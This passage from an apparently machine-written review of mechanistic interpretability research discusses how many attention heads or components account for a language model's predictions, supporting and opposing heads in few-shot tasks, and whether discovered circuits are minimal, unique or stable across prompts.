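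The antonym task therefore has more than one representation. The representation that is most consistent across formats is not the one that makes the model give antonyms, and the one that does differs between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A claim about a task vector needs to specify the prompt format, the token position and the test that the vector passed. A small set of heads could account well for the model's answers to "big →" and still lead to wrong predictions when the same question comes with four options, even if the model uses exactly the same heads.

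## Counting the heads behind a prediction

Most of the head counts so far were chosen cutoffs, such as Todd and colleagues' ten heads for GPT-J or Yin and Steinhardt's top 2%. The count for a single prediction also depends on a choice, even though each head adds a definite amount to the logit difference. Some heads push toward the answer and others push away from it, and the same prediction can rest on two heads or on dozens depending on how one treats the opposing heads.

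### One prediction, several counts

In an invented example, a model gives "small" a log-probability 1.8 nats higher than "big", and the whole difference comes from attention heads. Four heads contribute +1.0, +0.8, +0.6 and +0.4 nats, three contribute −0.9, −0.7 and −0.4, and a hundred more contribute +0.01 each. The positive contributions add up to 3.8 nats and the negative ones to −2.0, which leaves a net of 1.8. The absolute values add up to 5.8.

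A common way to count is to rank the heads by contribution and ask how many it takes to reach 90% of the total. The answer depends on which total one uses:

| Total | Nats | Heads needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 1.8 | 2 |
| Support only | 3.8 | 66 |
| Absolute size | 5.8 | 49 |

If we count net contributions, the two largest heads are enough, since 1.0 + 0.8 = 1.8 nats. If we count absolute contributions, the seven large heads reach only 4.8 of the required 5.22 nats, so 42 tiny heads are also needed, for a total of 49. If we count only supporting contributions, we need 66 heads, the four large supporting ones and 62 tiny ones.

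The participation ratio avoids choosing a cutoff. For contributions $c_i$, it is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |c_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

This ratio equals $n$ when $n$ heads contribute equally and 1 when only one head contributes. Here it is 5.8² / 3.63, or about 9. Without the hundred tiny heads it would be about 6, because they make up a sixth of the absolute total but barely change the sum of squares. Like the absolute count, the ratio does not distinguish heads that support the answer from heads that oppose it.

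The two largest heads match the model's 1.8-nat preference for "small" only because the remaining heads' 2.0 nats of support and 2.0 nats of opposition cancel on this prompt. If the opposing heads wrote half as much on another prompt, the model would prefer "small" by 2.8 nats, but the two-head circuit would still give 1.8. The total support and total opposition would be enough to get the right answer on both prompts without tracking all 107 heads, provided that someone could measure or predict how each total changes.

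The absolute total also depends on how finely we divide the model. If the heads that contribute +1.0 and −0.9 were counted as one component, that component would contribute +0.1. The absolute total would drop from 5.8 to 4.0, while the net would stay at 1.8.

### Thousands of components or dozens

These counts differ much more in real models. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) counts individual MLP neurons and attention-head channels, which are smaller units than heads. Each head in the main model has 64 channels. Each neuron or channel multiplies a fixed vector by one number and adds the result to the residual stream, so both can be ranked together. The main model, which Oskin trained using the GPT-2 small architecture, has 46,080 neurons and channels in total.

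The test used 115 next-token predictions that the model made with a probability of at least 0.3. The median number of components needed to reach 90% was 53 for the net, 11,974 for the support, and 23,971 for the absolute total. Across twelve public models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, the median ranged from 31 to 330 for the net and from 3,291 to 210,394 for the absolute total. Counting whole heads instead of channels reduced the main model's median for the net from 53 to 24.

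The net count hardly depends on the 90% cutoff. In five models that Oskin trained, raising the cutoff to 99% increased the count by only 16–25%. The ranking starts with the strongest supporters, and their sum reaches the net total long before any opposing component is added. In the invented example, the running total would climb to 3.8 before the three opposing heads brought it back to 1.8. A stable count therefore doesn't show that the opposing components are unimportant, because the counting stops before reaching them.

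Oskin gives other reasons for setting the opposition aside. Most of it comes from very many tiny contributions, and much of what a layer writes seems to be routine maintenance of the residual stream. In the main model, a fixed linear map of the incoming state accounted for 74% of a typical layer's update, regardless of what the model was about to predict. Oskin also looked for components dedicated to suppressing a rival answer, using pairs of positions that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. Removing the eight components that most suppressed the losing token made that token win on only 8–26% of pairs, and removing the eight that most suppressed any other token would have had a similar effect.

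This is reasonable evidence about the readout used in these counts, which was the logit of a single token relative to the average token. Many components that lower the logit of "small" on this measure probably lower the logits of similar words too. Comparing the logits of two possible answers cancels whatever affects both equally. The remaining opposition affects the choice between them, and it can be much more concentrated.

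### How few components can produce the answer

Oskin also searched for the smallest set of components that could produce a prediction by itself. The search starts with the shortest list of top-ranked components whose removal changes the prediction, about 13 in the main model. It keeps these at the position where the model predicts the next token, sets every other neuron and channel at that position to zero, and lets the remaining components recompute their outputs. If the predicted token changes, the search adds back components that normally feed the ones whose outputs have weakened. Once the original token returns, the search removes every component that isn't needed to keep it.

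The median set had 8 components in the main model and between 2 and 16 in the twelve public models. The median was 2 in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Random sets of the same size never reproduced the prediction in any model, and the same number of top-ranked components reproduced at most 22% of predictions.

The test for these sets is fairly lenient, however, because the model only has to produce the same token, by any margin. In the invented example, the head that contributes +1.0 would pass alone, because with everything else at zero the model would still favor "small", by 1.0 nats instead of 1.8. Setting the other components to zero removes the opposition as well as the support, so a small contribution can be enough. The size of such a set is therefore a poor guide to how many components determine the strength of a preference.

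The other positions also run normally throughout, so an attention channel in the set can bring in results that thousands of components computed earlier in the text. On a few-shot prompt, these would include anything the model had computed about each example. Oskin states explicitly that eight components have to be active at this one position, and that eight could not run the whole model.

The search also can't identify the components in advance, because it checks at every step whether the model still gives the known answer. It fails on some predictions, and the reported sizes leave those out. For Qwen2.5 7B, it found a set of components for 32 of 60 predictions.

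In each model, 79–100% of the components in these sets appeared in the set for only one prediction. This is the most discouraging result for anyone who hopes to find a circuit on one prompt and use it on the next. The search may account for part of it, though. When Oskin ran the search on the same prediction from two different starting points, the two sets typically shared less than a third of their combined members. If one prediction has several sufficient sets, the search could return different sets for two predictions that share a mechanism.

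The predictions also came from ordinary text, so each one had its own subject and answer. Few-shot prompts for the same task should have more in common. The success of function vectors suggests that they do, since the same few heads work on new queries. Two channels of one head count as different components here, which makes recurrence look rarer than it would if whole heads were counted.

### Writers and cancellers

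Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for opposing heads on few-shot prompts, using the difference between two answers as the readout. Each prompt lists four labeled pairs of digits and one unlabeled pair, as in "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The model has to infer the rule and continue with the right label. In this example, the label is A when the digits add up to more than 7, so the answer is "A". Wang used hierarchical rules, which compare the digits with a threshold or with each other, and modular rules, which depend on whether the digits' sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang tested both families of rules in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, giving six settings.

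Direct logit attribution on 192 prompts narrowed the heads to 20–30 candidates per setting, including heads that opposed the correct label. Wang then built 200 pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules, and measured how much of the resulting change in the readout passed directly from each candidate to the output. Wang called heads that moved the readout toward the correct label by at least 5% of the full change writers, and heads that moved it away by at least 5% cancellers. The six settings had 54 writers and 27 cancellers, counting a head again if it had a role in both rule families.

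Finally, Wang set each group's outputs to zero on 500 new prompts. The table gives accuracy and the change, in nats, in the log-probability difference between the correct and incorrect labels.

| Setting | Writers / cancellers | Without writers | Without cancellers | Without both | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without cancellers | Accuracy without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 8 / 6 | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% | 57.6% |
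| Hierarchical, 1B | 9 / 4 | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 10 / 4 | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Modular, 410M | 8 / 3 | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Modular, 1B | 8 / 6 | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% | 38.6% |
| Modular, 1.4B | 11 / 4 | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% | 50.4% |

In every setting, removing the writers weakened the model's preference for the correct label, and removing the cancellers strengthened it. The roles that Wang assigned to single heads therefore predicted the direction of each group's effect on new prompts. The effects were also nearly additive, since the effect of removing both groups was within 0.09 nats of the sum of their separate effects.

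The first row is a real case of the cancellation in the invented example. Eight of the 14 heads supplied 0.25 nats of support, and the other six supplied 0.29 nats of opposition. Someone who removed all 14 at once would have seen no change in the average readout and might have concluded that the heads didn't matter.

Both results depend partly on the kind of ablation. When Wang used mean ablation instead, the separate effects kept their direction, but removing all 14 heads lowered the readout by 0.17 nats. The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects also grew, reaching 0.17 nats in one setting.

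In the 410M model on modular rules, removing both groups lowered the average readout by 0.14 nats but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. This can happen because the average depends on the size of every change, while accuracy changes only when a readout crosses zero. Suppose an intervention changes the readouts on three prompts from −0.1, −0.1 and +2.0 to +0.1, +0.1 and +1.0. The average falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but the number of correct answers rises from one to three. A circuit that predicts one measure well may therefore predict the other badly.

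Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points, which Wang takes as evidence that these heads hurt performance. But the models were already bad at these tasks, and the labels may not have been balanced. If all rules and pairs of digits are equally likely, always giving the label for "no" is right about 61% of the time on the hierarchical rules and 71% on the modular ones. All six intact models scored below that, so a removal could raise accuracy just by making the model give the more common label more often. This could also explain why replacing the writers with their averages raised accuracy by 4 to 9 points on all three modular settings, even though these heads support the correct label. The paired prompts are better evidence that the heads respond to the rule, because they change the examples but not the query.

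The cancellers' output depends on the content of the prompt. Wang took the strongest canceller in each setting, kept its attention weights fixed, and shuffled the information it read from each position. This removed 52–83% of its opposition to the correct label, whereas shuffling would not have removed a constant bias against one label.

It is less clear whether these heads also make up a function vector. Wang selected them by their direct contribution to the answer, while Todd and colleagues selected heads by how much they restored the right answer on shuffled prompts, and Wang did not compare the two selections. A head whose normal output makes the right answer less likely would get a negative score in Todd and colleagues' ranking, so a function vector would leave out such opposing heads, as the two-head circuit does.

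Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effect doesn't solve the problem either, because it finds mostly cancellers in one family of rules and mostly writers in the other. When Wang took the 20 heads with the largest single ablation effects in each setting, the lists for the hierarchical rules contained 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers. The lists for the modular rules contained 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers.

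### The same head can change sides

Heads kept their roles as writers or cancellers across the two rule families, which share a format and a pair of labels, but not always on other tasks. Wang removed the 410M model's groups of heads on four-shot prompts for antonyms and capital cities. On capitals, removing either group of cancellers raised the logit of the right answer, as expected. On antonyms, removing the cancellers identified on the hierarchical rules lowered that logit by 1.56, so the group had been supporting the answer. The strongest canceller on both rule families, a head in layer 11, also supported the right answer on antonyms, though only by 0.07, and had almost no effect on capitals.

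The size of the antonym result is uncertain because Wang measured only the right answer's logit for these tasks. Removing heads also changes the final normalization, which rescales every logit. Oskin found that after removals in GPT-2, the predicted token's logit and its lead over the nearest competitor moved in opposite directions in up to 45% of cases. Some of the 1.56 drop could therefore be a shift that the other words' logits shared.

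Gao and Gao give an example of opposition that seems useful. In their main model, Qwen3 4B, 24 heads in the later layers, which they call brakes, write against whichever label appeared most recently in the prompt. Removing all of them raised the average preference for the right label by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. The brakes lower this average, but they also make the answer depend less on the order of the examples, a benefit that an average over many orders doesn't show. The heads that look up the labels favor recent examples, and without the brakes the model tends to favor whichever label came last.

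A circuit without these opposing heads can outperform the full model. When Gao and Gao kept 189 heads and replaced every other head's output at the query position with outputs from other prompts, the preference for the right label was more than twice the full model's. On balance, the replaced heads in the later layers had been opposing the answer.

Whether this counts as success depends on the goal. For this reason, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, uses two scores, both based on a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so it rewards a circuit for including helpful components even if it overshoots the model. The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalizes both overshooting and falling short. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the distance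 when the aim is to explain everything the model does, including unwanted behavior. Predicting the strength of a preference also requires the circuit to match the model. But a small distance on one set of prompts can come from cancellation. In the invented example, the two-head circuit matches the model exactly, so its distance at that size is zero.

Suppressing heads that favor a wrong answer also can't supply a right answer that the model was unable to produce. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that define endings for made-up words, show three of the four possible combinations, and ask for the fourth. A model can get the right answer by combining the definitions, or a wrong one by copying an ending from the most similar example. In several models, disabling the five heads that most favored the copied answer made that answer less likely, but models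 that had preferred it still did. The researchers then trained a 360-million-parameter model with a penalty that stopped ten such heads from attending to the misleading ending, but it still never produced the right word. The accuracy gains in Wang's experiments probably came from prompts where the right label already had almost enough support to be chosen.

### Removing heads one at a time or together

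In Gao and Gao's main model, the heads that work against the right label are easy to overlook, because removing any one of them raises the preference for that label by at most 0.13 nats. The heads that support the label also have small individual effects. When the researchers removed twenty heads that look up the labels of matching examples, the preference fell by 0.74 nats, but removing any one of those heads lowered it by at most 0.09 nats.

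In Llama 3.2 3B the contrast was greater still. Gao and Gao removed each of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 separately. No head changed the preference by more than 0.12 nats, and 271 of them changed it by 0.03 or less. A threshold of 0.2 nats would have given a count of zero. But when Gao and Gao removed the 24 heads ranked as the strongest brakes together on new prompts, the preference rose by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. Removing the 20 strongest supporters lowered it by 0.56 nats, compared with no change for random heads. The small single-head effects were evidently accurate enough to rank the heads.

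One explanation for such large groups is that each head can write only a small amount. If so, amplifying a few heads should compensate for removing the rest. Gao and Gao tested this in Qwen3 4B by removing 17 of the 20 supporting heads, which lowered the preference by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four recovered only about half of the loss, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. They conclude that the other 17 heads carry information that these three lack. The test isn't decisive, because later layers don't normally receive such large outputs and may not handle them well.

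Removing a group of heads can have a larger effect than the sum of removing each head alone if the heads can substitute for one another, or a smaller effect if they depend on one another. Other components may also compensate for a removal. In Oskin's main model, the logit of the predicted token fell by only 42–50% of what the removed components had contributed.

The effect of removing a group of induction heads varies widely between models, and removing them together with other heads can have a smaller effect than the sum of the separate removals. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the effect of removing the five strongest induction heads in several models, on repeating sequences of random tokens. The removal destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of each model's improvement on the repeated part. In the four models where removing these five heads alone mattered, the paper also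 reports the effect of removing the rest of a larger community of heads that contained them. The two separate effects added up to well over the effect of removing the whole community, so crediting each group with its separate effect would count some of the improvement twice.

### Redundancy differs between models

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, compared the effects of groups of heads with those of single heads in five models that process both images and text. Their task involves no examples, so it is evidence about redundancy in general, not about in-context learning. They showed a model a picture of an object in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what color a strawberry usually is. The models often answered "blue". The researchers used only the pictures for which a model correctly answered both this question ("red") and a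 question about the color in the picture ("blue").

They used activation patching to find the heads that moved the answer from the color in the picture to the usual color, then set those heads' outputs to zero at the last token. The table shows how often "red" changed to another answer when they zeroed the whole group or only its most influential head.

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads in the group | Answers changed, whole group | Answers changed, strongest head |
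|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 576 | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 784 | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 1,024 | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 208 | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 672 | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, the 21 heads affected answers mainly as a group. Of the answers that changed when the researchers removed all 21 heads, 85.5% stayed the same whichever single head they removed. In PaliGemma 3B, removing one head in layer 15 was enough to change most of the answers, and only 35.3% of the answers that depended on the group stayed the same whichever single head was removed. Someone who studied only PaliGemma 3B might reasonably describe the mechanism as one main head with some supporting heads, but that description would be badly wrong for Qwen-VL 7B.

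Counting changed answers exaggerates the difference between removing a group of heads and removing each head alone, because removing a head can weaken an answer without changing it. Lietzow and colleagues found that removing one head reduced the lead of the usual color by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, even where the mechanism was spread over many heads. If removing either of two heads reduces a 2-logit lead by 1.5 logits, neither removal changes the answer alone, but removing both does if their effects add. Measuring the lead would capture each head's effect, so some of the apparent redundancy in the table may be individual effects adding up.

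Lietzow and colleagues attribute the differences in redundancy to architecture, but their figures suggest that size matters at least as much. They tested Qwen-VL and PaliGemma in two sizes each, and the strongest head changed far fewer answers in the larger model of each family. It changed 9.4% versus 41.1% in Qwen-VL, and 18.1% versus 58.7% in PaliGemma. The larger models also have more heads (784 versus 576 in Qwen-VL, and 672 versus 208 in PaliGemma), so each head may contribute less.

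## Whether a small circuit is unique and stable

If several heads can do the same job, a small circuit found by a search may be one of many. Finding a small sufficient circuit doesn't show that it is *unique*, meaning that no other small set of heads would suffice, or *stable*, meaning that the search finds the same set when the prompts change. Neither property implies the other. A search that always breaks ties the same way can keep returning the same circuit even if many others would work, and a model could have exactly one sufficient circuit for each phrasing of a task but a different one for every phrasing.

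A circuit mainly needs to be stable to predict the model's answers to new prompts. Uniqueness matters more for predicting the effects of interventions, since removing one sufficient circuit may change little if the model has another.

### What "minimal" guarantees

Researchers often call a circuit minimal, which sounds like a claim that it is the smallest one, or the only one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define several kinds of minimality, and the kind that a careful search usually delivers implies neither. Let $\Phi(C)$ be true if circuit $C$ passes some chosen test of faithfulness. Then $C$ is locally minimal if

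$$\Phi(C)\ \text{is true, and}\ \Phi(C \setminus \{i\})\ \text{is false for every component } i \in C$$

In an invented example, heads A and B each add 1 nat to the margin of "small" over "big", and head C subtracts 1, so the model's margin is 1 nat. A circuit counts as faithful if its margin is within half a nat of the model's. The circuit of all three heads is locally minimal because removing any one head makes it unfaithful: the margin falls to 0 without A or without B, and rises to 2 without C. But A alone and B alone each give a margin of 1 too, so there are two smallest faithful circuits, each a third the size of the three-head circuit.

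A stricter standard, subset-minimality, requires that removing any *group* of components breaks the circuit. The three-head circuit fails because A still works when B and C are both removed. Even a subset-minimal circuit need not be the smallest. Hadad and colleagues give an example from logic in which two components jointly compute what a third computes alone. The pair is subset-minimal because neither works without the other.

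Automated searches commonly start from the whole model and drop one component at a time as long as the circuit stays faithful. On the example above, such a search would stop at once with all three heads. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Opposing heads violate this condition, because A is faithful alone, adding B makes the circuit overshoot, and adding C makes it faithful again. The cancellers and brakes that Wang and Gao and Gao found on few-shot prompts suggest that the condition will often fail there too, at least when a circuit has to match the strength of the model's preference.

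### Fitting a gate to every head

Most of the rankings that identify important heads ablate or patch one head at a time. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, instead fitted all heads together. They multiplied each head's output by a gate $G_{\ell h}$ between 0 and 1, left the model's weights unchanged, and adjusted the gates by gradient descent to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell h})$$

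The first term rewards correct text. The second pushes gates open if $\lambda$ is positive and closed if it is negative. Here, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse sigmoid function, clipped so that the first term dominates.

A single fit would be ambiguous, since a gate could end up near 1 either because the task depends on the head or because nothing pushed the gate down. So Nam and colleagues first fitted the gates with $\lambda = 0$, then continued from that point twice, once with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates open, to get $G^+$, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them closed, to get $G^-$. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open when pushed closed (scored by $G^-$), interfering if its gate stays closed when pushed open (scored by $1 - G^+$), and irrelevant if its gate moves whichever way it is pushed (scored by $G^+(1 - G^-)$).

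They fitted four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on syntax, common-sense and mathematics problems, ten times each with different random seeds. The table gives the share of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5. The last two columns show the range across the four models.

| Task | Average | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 26% | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
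| Common sense | 27% | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 53% | 18–38% | 74–81% |

In the 8B model, which has 1,024 heads, about 14 heads were facilitating in every run on syntax and about 259 on mathematics. At most 1.3% of heads interfered in all ten runs, but 14–59% interfered in at least one.

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many overlapping circuits that are each sufficient, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. But the selection of heads was far from random. If each syntax run had picked its 26% of heads by chance, about one head in a million would have appeared in all ten runs, and about 95% would have appeared in at least one. The actual overlap suggests a small core that every run needs, a large pool of heads that can substitute for one another, and nearly a third that no run needed.

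Some of the variation could come from the fitting procedure converging to different solutions, but within a run the scores do predict the effects of switching heads off. Starting from the fitted gates, switching off the heads with the highest facilitation scores lowered the probability of the correct text, switching off interfering heads raised it, and switching off irrelevant heads changed it little. The count for mathematics is probably high because the task is broad, since the target texts are worked solutions that also require English and mathematical notation.

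These three tasks were not few-shot, but Nam and colleagues also fitted gates on six of Todd and colleagues' few-shot tasks, including antonyms, in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. Heads with unusually high average indirect effects had clearly higher facilitation scores than the rest. For this comparison, Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score over ten fits, because a head may be necessary in one circuit but irrelevant in another.

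### Switching off examples but not instructions

A contrastive version of the method looks for heads that one prompt format needs and another can do without. It fits a single set of gates to the difference between two losses,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

so the gates have to preserve performance on one format while destroying it on the other. Nam and colleagues compared ordinary few-shot prompts of ten examples with prompts that contained an instruction and one example. They fitted the gates on five of the six tasks and tested them on the sixth.

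When the gates were fitted to suppress the few-shot format, few-shot accuracy on the held-out task fell to zero. Instruction accuracy remained mostly intact on three of the six tasks: country capitals, English-to-French translation and the past tense. When the gates were fitted to suppress instructions instead, few-shot accuracy remained mostly intact on four: capitalization, translation, the past tense and plurals. The separation was uneven for plurals. Gates that suppressed instructions cut instruction accuracy from 98% to 0% and few-shot accuracy only from 98% to 92%, but gates that suppressed the few-shot format also cut instruction accuracy from 98% to 21%. For antonyms, suppressing either format also substantially reduced accuracy with the other.

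Gates fitted on five tasks also worked on a sixth, which is good evidence that some heads serve one format across tasks. This fits with Davidson and colleagues' finding that instructions and examples share only a few of their top 20 heads. The experiment doesn't show that the two formats use separate circuits in the intact model, because the gates were fitted to break one format and spare the other. The instruction prompts also contained an example, so the experiment partly compares ten examples with one.

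### Circuits with almost nothing in common

Apart from these few-shot experiments, the 2026 studies that most directly test whether language-model circuits are unique or stable found their circuits on prompts without worked examples, so those results are only indirect evidence about in-context learning.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case against uniqueness in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They worked mainly with GPT-2 small and Wang and colleagues' task of completing a sentence with the right name. They used gradient descent to choose each circuit from about 32,500 connections between components, and set every connection outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

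The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either. On eight other tasks or subtasks, mostly about grammar, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11% and scored at least 91%. Repeating the search 20 times on the names task produced circuits that averaged 99.6% accuracy but had only 11 connections common to all of them.

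Chen and colleagues argue that this is expected in a large network. Each connection adds approximately a fixed amount to the readout, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of connections, so many different subsets must add up to nearly the same total. As long as the model gives the right name a clearly higher score, all these subsets produce the same answer. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many that can perform the task. They also argue that these alternatives are all active in normal operation, unlike Wang and colleagues' backup heads.

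Other results in the same paper suggest that the circuits share some structure. Two random circuits of these sizes would have about 46 connections in common, so the pair shares twice as many as expected by chance, even though the search penalized sharing. Twenty random circuits would have no connections common to all of them, but the 20 circuits in the paper had 11. Those 11 reached over 90% accuracy by themselves, and three of them, which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one late attention head to the output, reached 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model barely changed accuracy, but removing any two dropped it to about 31%.

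The two circuits also don't behave like independent mechanisms. Removing the first one leaves 93% of the second one's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing would give. If the second circuit could do the task alone inside the running model, accuracy should stay high. The test is imperfect, because the search favored circuits whose removal ruins performance, and the many other connections left in place may interfere. But it suggests the few shared connections matter a lot.

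The overlap between two circuits' connections is also a poor measure of the overlap between their heads. A circuit with over a thousand connections could include most of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so two circuits could use many of the same heads and differ only in how they connect them.

The test is also as lenient as Oskin's, since the right name can win by any margin. When Chen and colleagues used another search method, Edge Pruning, the overlap depended heavily on what the circuits had to match. Many small circuits can pick the same answer as the model, but fewer reproduce how strongly the model prefers it. On the names task, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the loss only rewarded the right answer, and by 34% when the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. On a task about completing code documentation, the figures were 11%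 and 34%.

### Different circuits, possibly one mechanism

Two circuits can differ even when the model computes the answer in only one way. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task in Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt gives five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then repeats the first five words, and the model has to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed condition, and searched for a circuit three times for each condition and model, which gave 75 circuits.

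Circuits from different bands overlapped by 37–76% on average, slightly less than circuits from the same band. By the usual reading, the model would have somewhat different mechanisms for rare and common words. The functional tests gave no support for that:

- Connections found in only one band's circuit helped on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own.
- In models above 70 million parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
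- Replacing the residual stream at the last token with the one from a prompt in another band made the model give that prompt's answer at least 94% of the time in the same models.

Repeated searches on the same band, each with a different draw of prompts, also found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three circuits, but a circuit found with one draw did as well on another draw's prompts as on its own. The search discards connections whose removal has little effect, so if two routes carry the same information, small differences in the prompts can determine which one it keeps.

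The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules to check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLPs. In those models, circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on the same rule. The connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

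This is a good argument that structural differences alone don't establish different mechanisms. It only partly addresses the claim by Chen and colleagues that one model supports a task in several separate ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons circuits might differ: the search is unstable, one computation has many minimal descriptions, or the model has several independent pathways. They find support for the first two and say that their results can't settle the third, which would require ablating several circuits. The circuits found by Bayat Makou and colleagues also overlap far more than the 4% that Chen and colleagues reached by deliberately reducing the overlap between circuits.

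The choice of task may explain much of the disagreement. Copying a repeated sequence is close to pure induction and may well have a single mechanism. The names task is less uniform, because the sentence can mention the repeated name first or second. When Chen and colleagues mixed the two orders, they found that the three-connection path was hard to avoid. For each order separately, they found sparse, accurate circuits that contained none of the three connections.

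### When the wording changes

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes the instability caused by resampling prompts from that caused by rephrasing them. It studies GPT-2 and Pythia models on the names task, subject–verb agreement, and giving a year later than the one in the prompt.

Better scoring reduces the sampling part. A standard method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, moves the input in $K$ steps from a corrupted prompt to a clean one. If $a_k$ is an activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ the gradient of the readout with respect to it, the standard score and Wu and colleagues' replacement, conductance, are

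$$\text{standard: } \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{conductance: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

The standard score assumes that the activation changes by the same amount at every step, while conductance weights each gradient by the actual change at that step. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, the circuits chosen by conductance overlapped with one another at least as much as those chosen by the standard score, and often more.

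The effect of wording persisted when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Templates also separated the circuits on the other tasks and in Pythia 160M. In one case, a circuit meant to promote plural verbs made the model favor singular verbs when it was patched in from a different sentence. Since a task can be phrased in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. In models trained to have mostly zero weights, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so it is unclear whether such training helps.

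However, the copying experiments show that low overlap doesn't prove a circuit will fail on another template. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested for failure directly in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter but not the rule, and found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then ran each circuit on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise.

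| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which item is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred in both directions in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs, except on the task of completing a repeated sequence, where every pair transferred both ways. This supports the idea that Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a task with one mechanism, and that their result may not hold for most tasks.

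One-way transfer is harder to interpret because one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap. The losses could be large either way. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit found on prompts that asked about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts, but only 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth. The prompts had the same wording and rule, and differed only in the position of the relevant item. The circuits for the first and eighth items shared 41% of their connections. Chen and colleagues' circuits shared 4% and did equally well on the same prompts, so overlap is a poor guide to whether one circuit can replace another.

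A high average score can hide this kind of variation. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an even mixture of addition and box prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits found on one task alone had faithfulness scores of −0.17 and 0.12 on the other, so the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as high as the circuit found on each task alone. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the box circuit. Few-shot prompts for one task could also involve a mixture of mechanisms. Opiełka and colleagues found that the same FV heads write nearly orthogonal vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice questions, which suggests how this could happen.

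### One circuit per prompt

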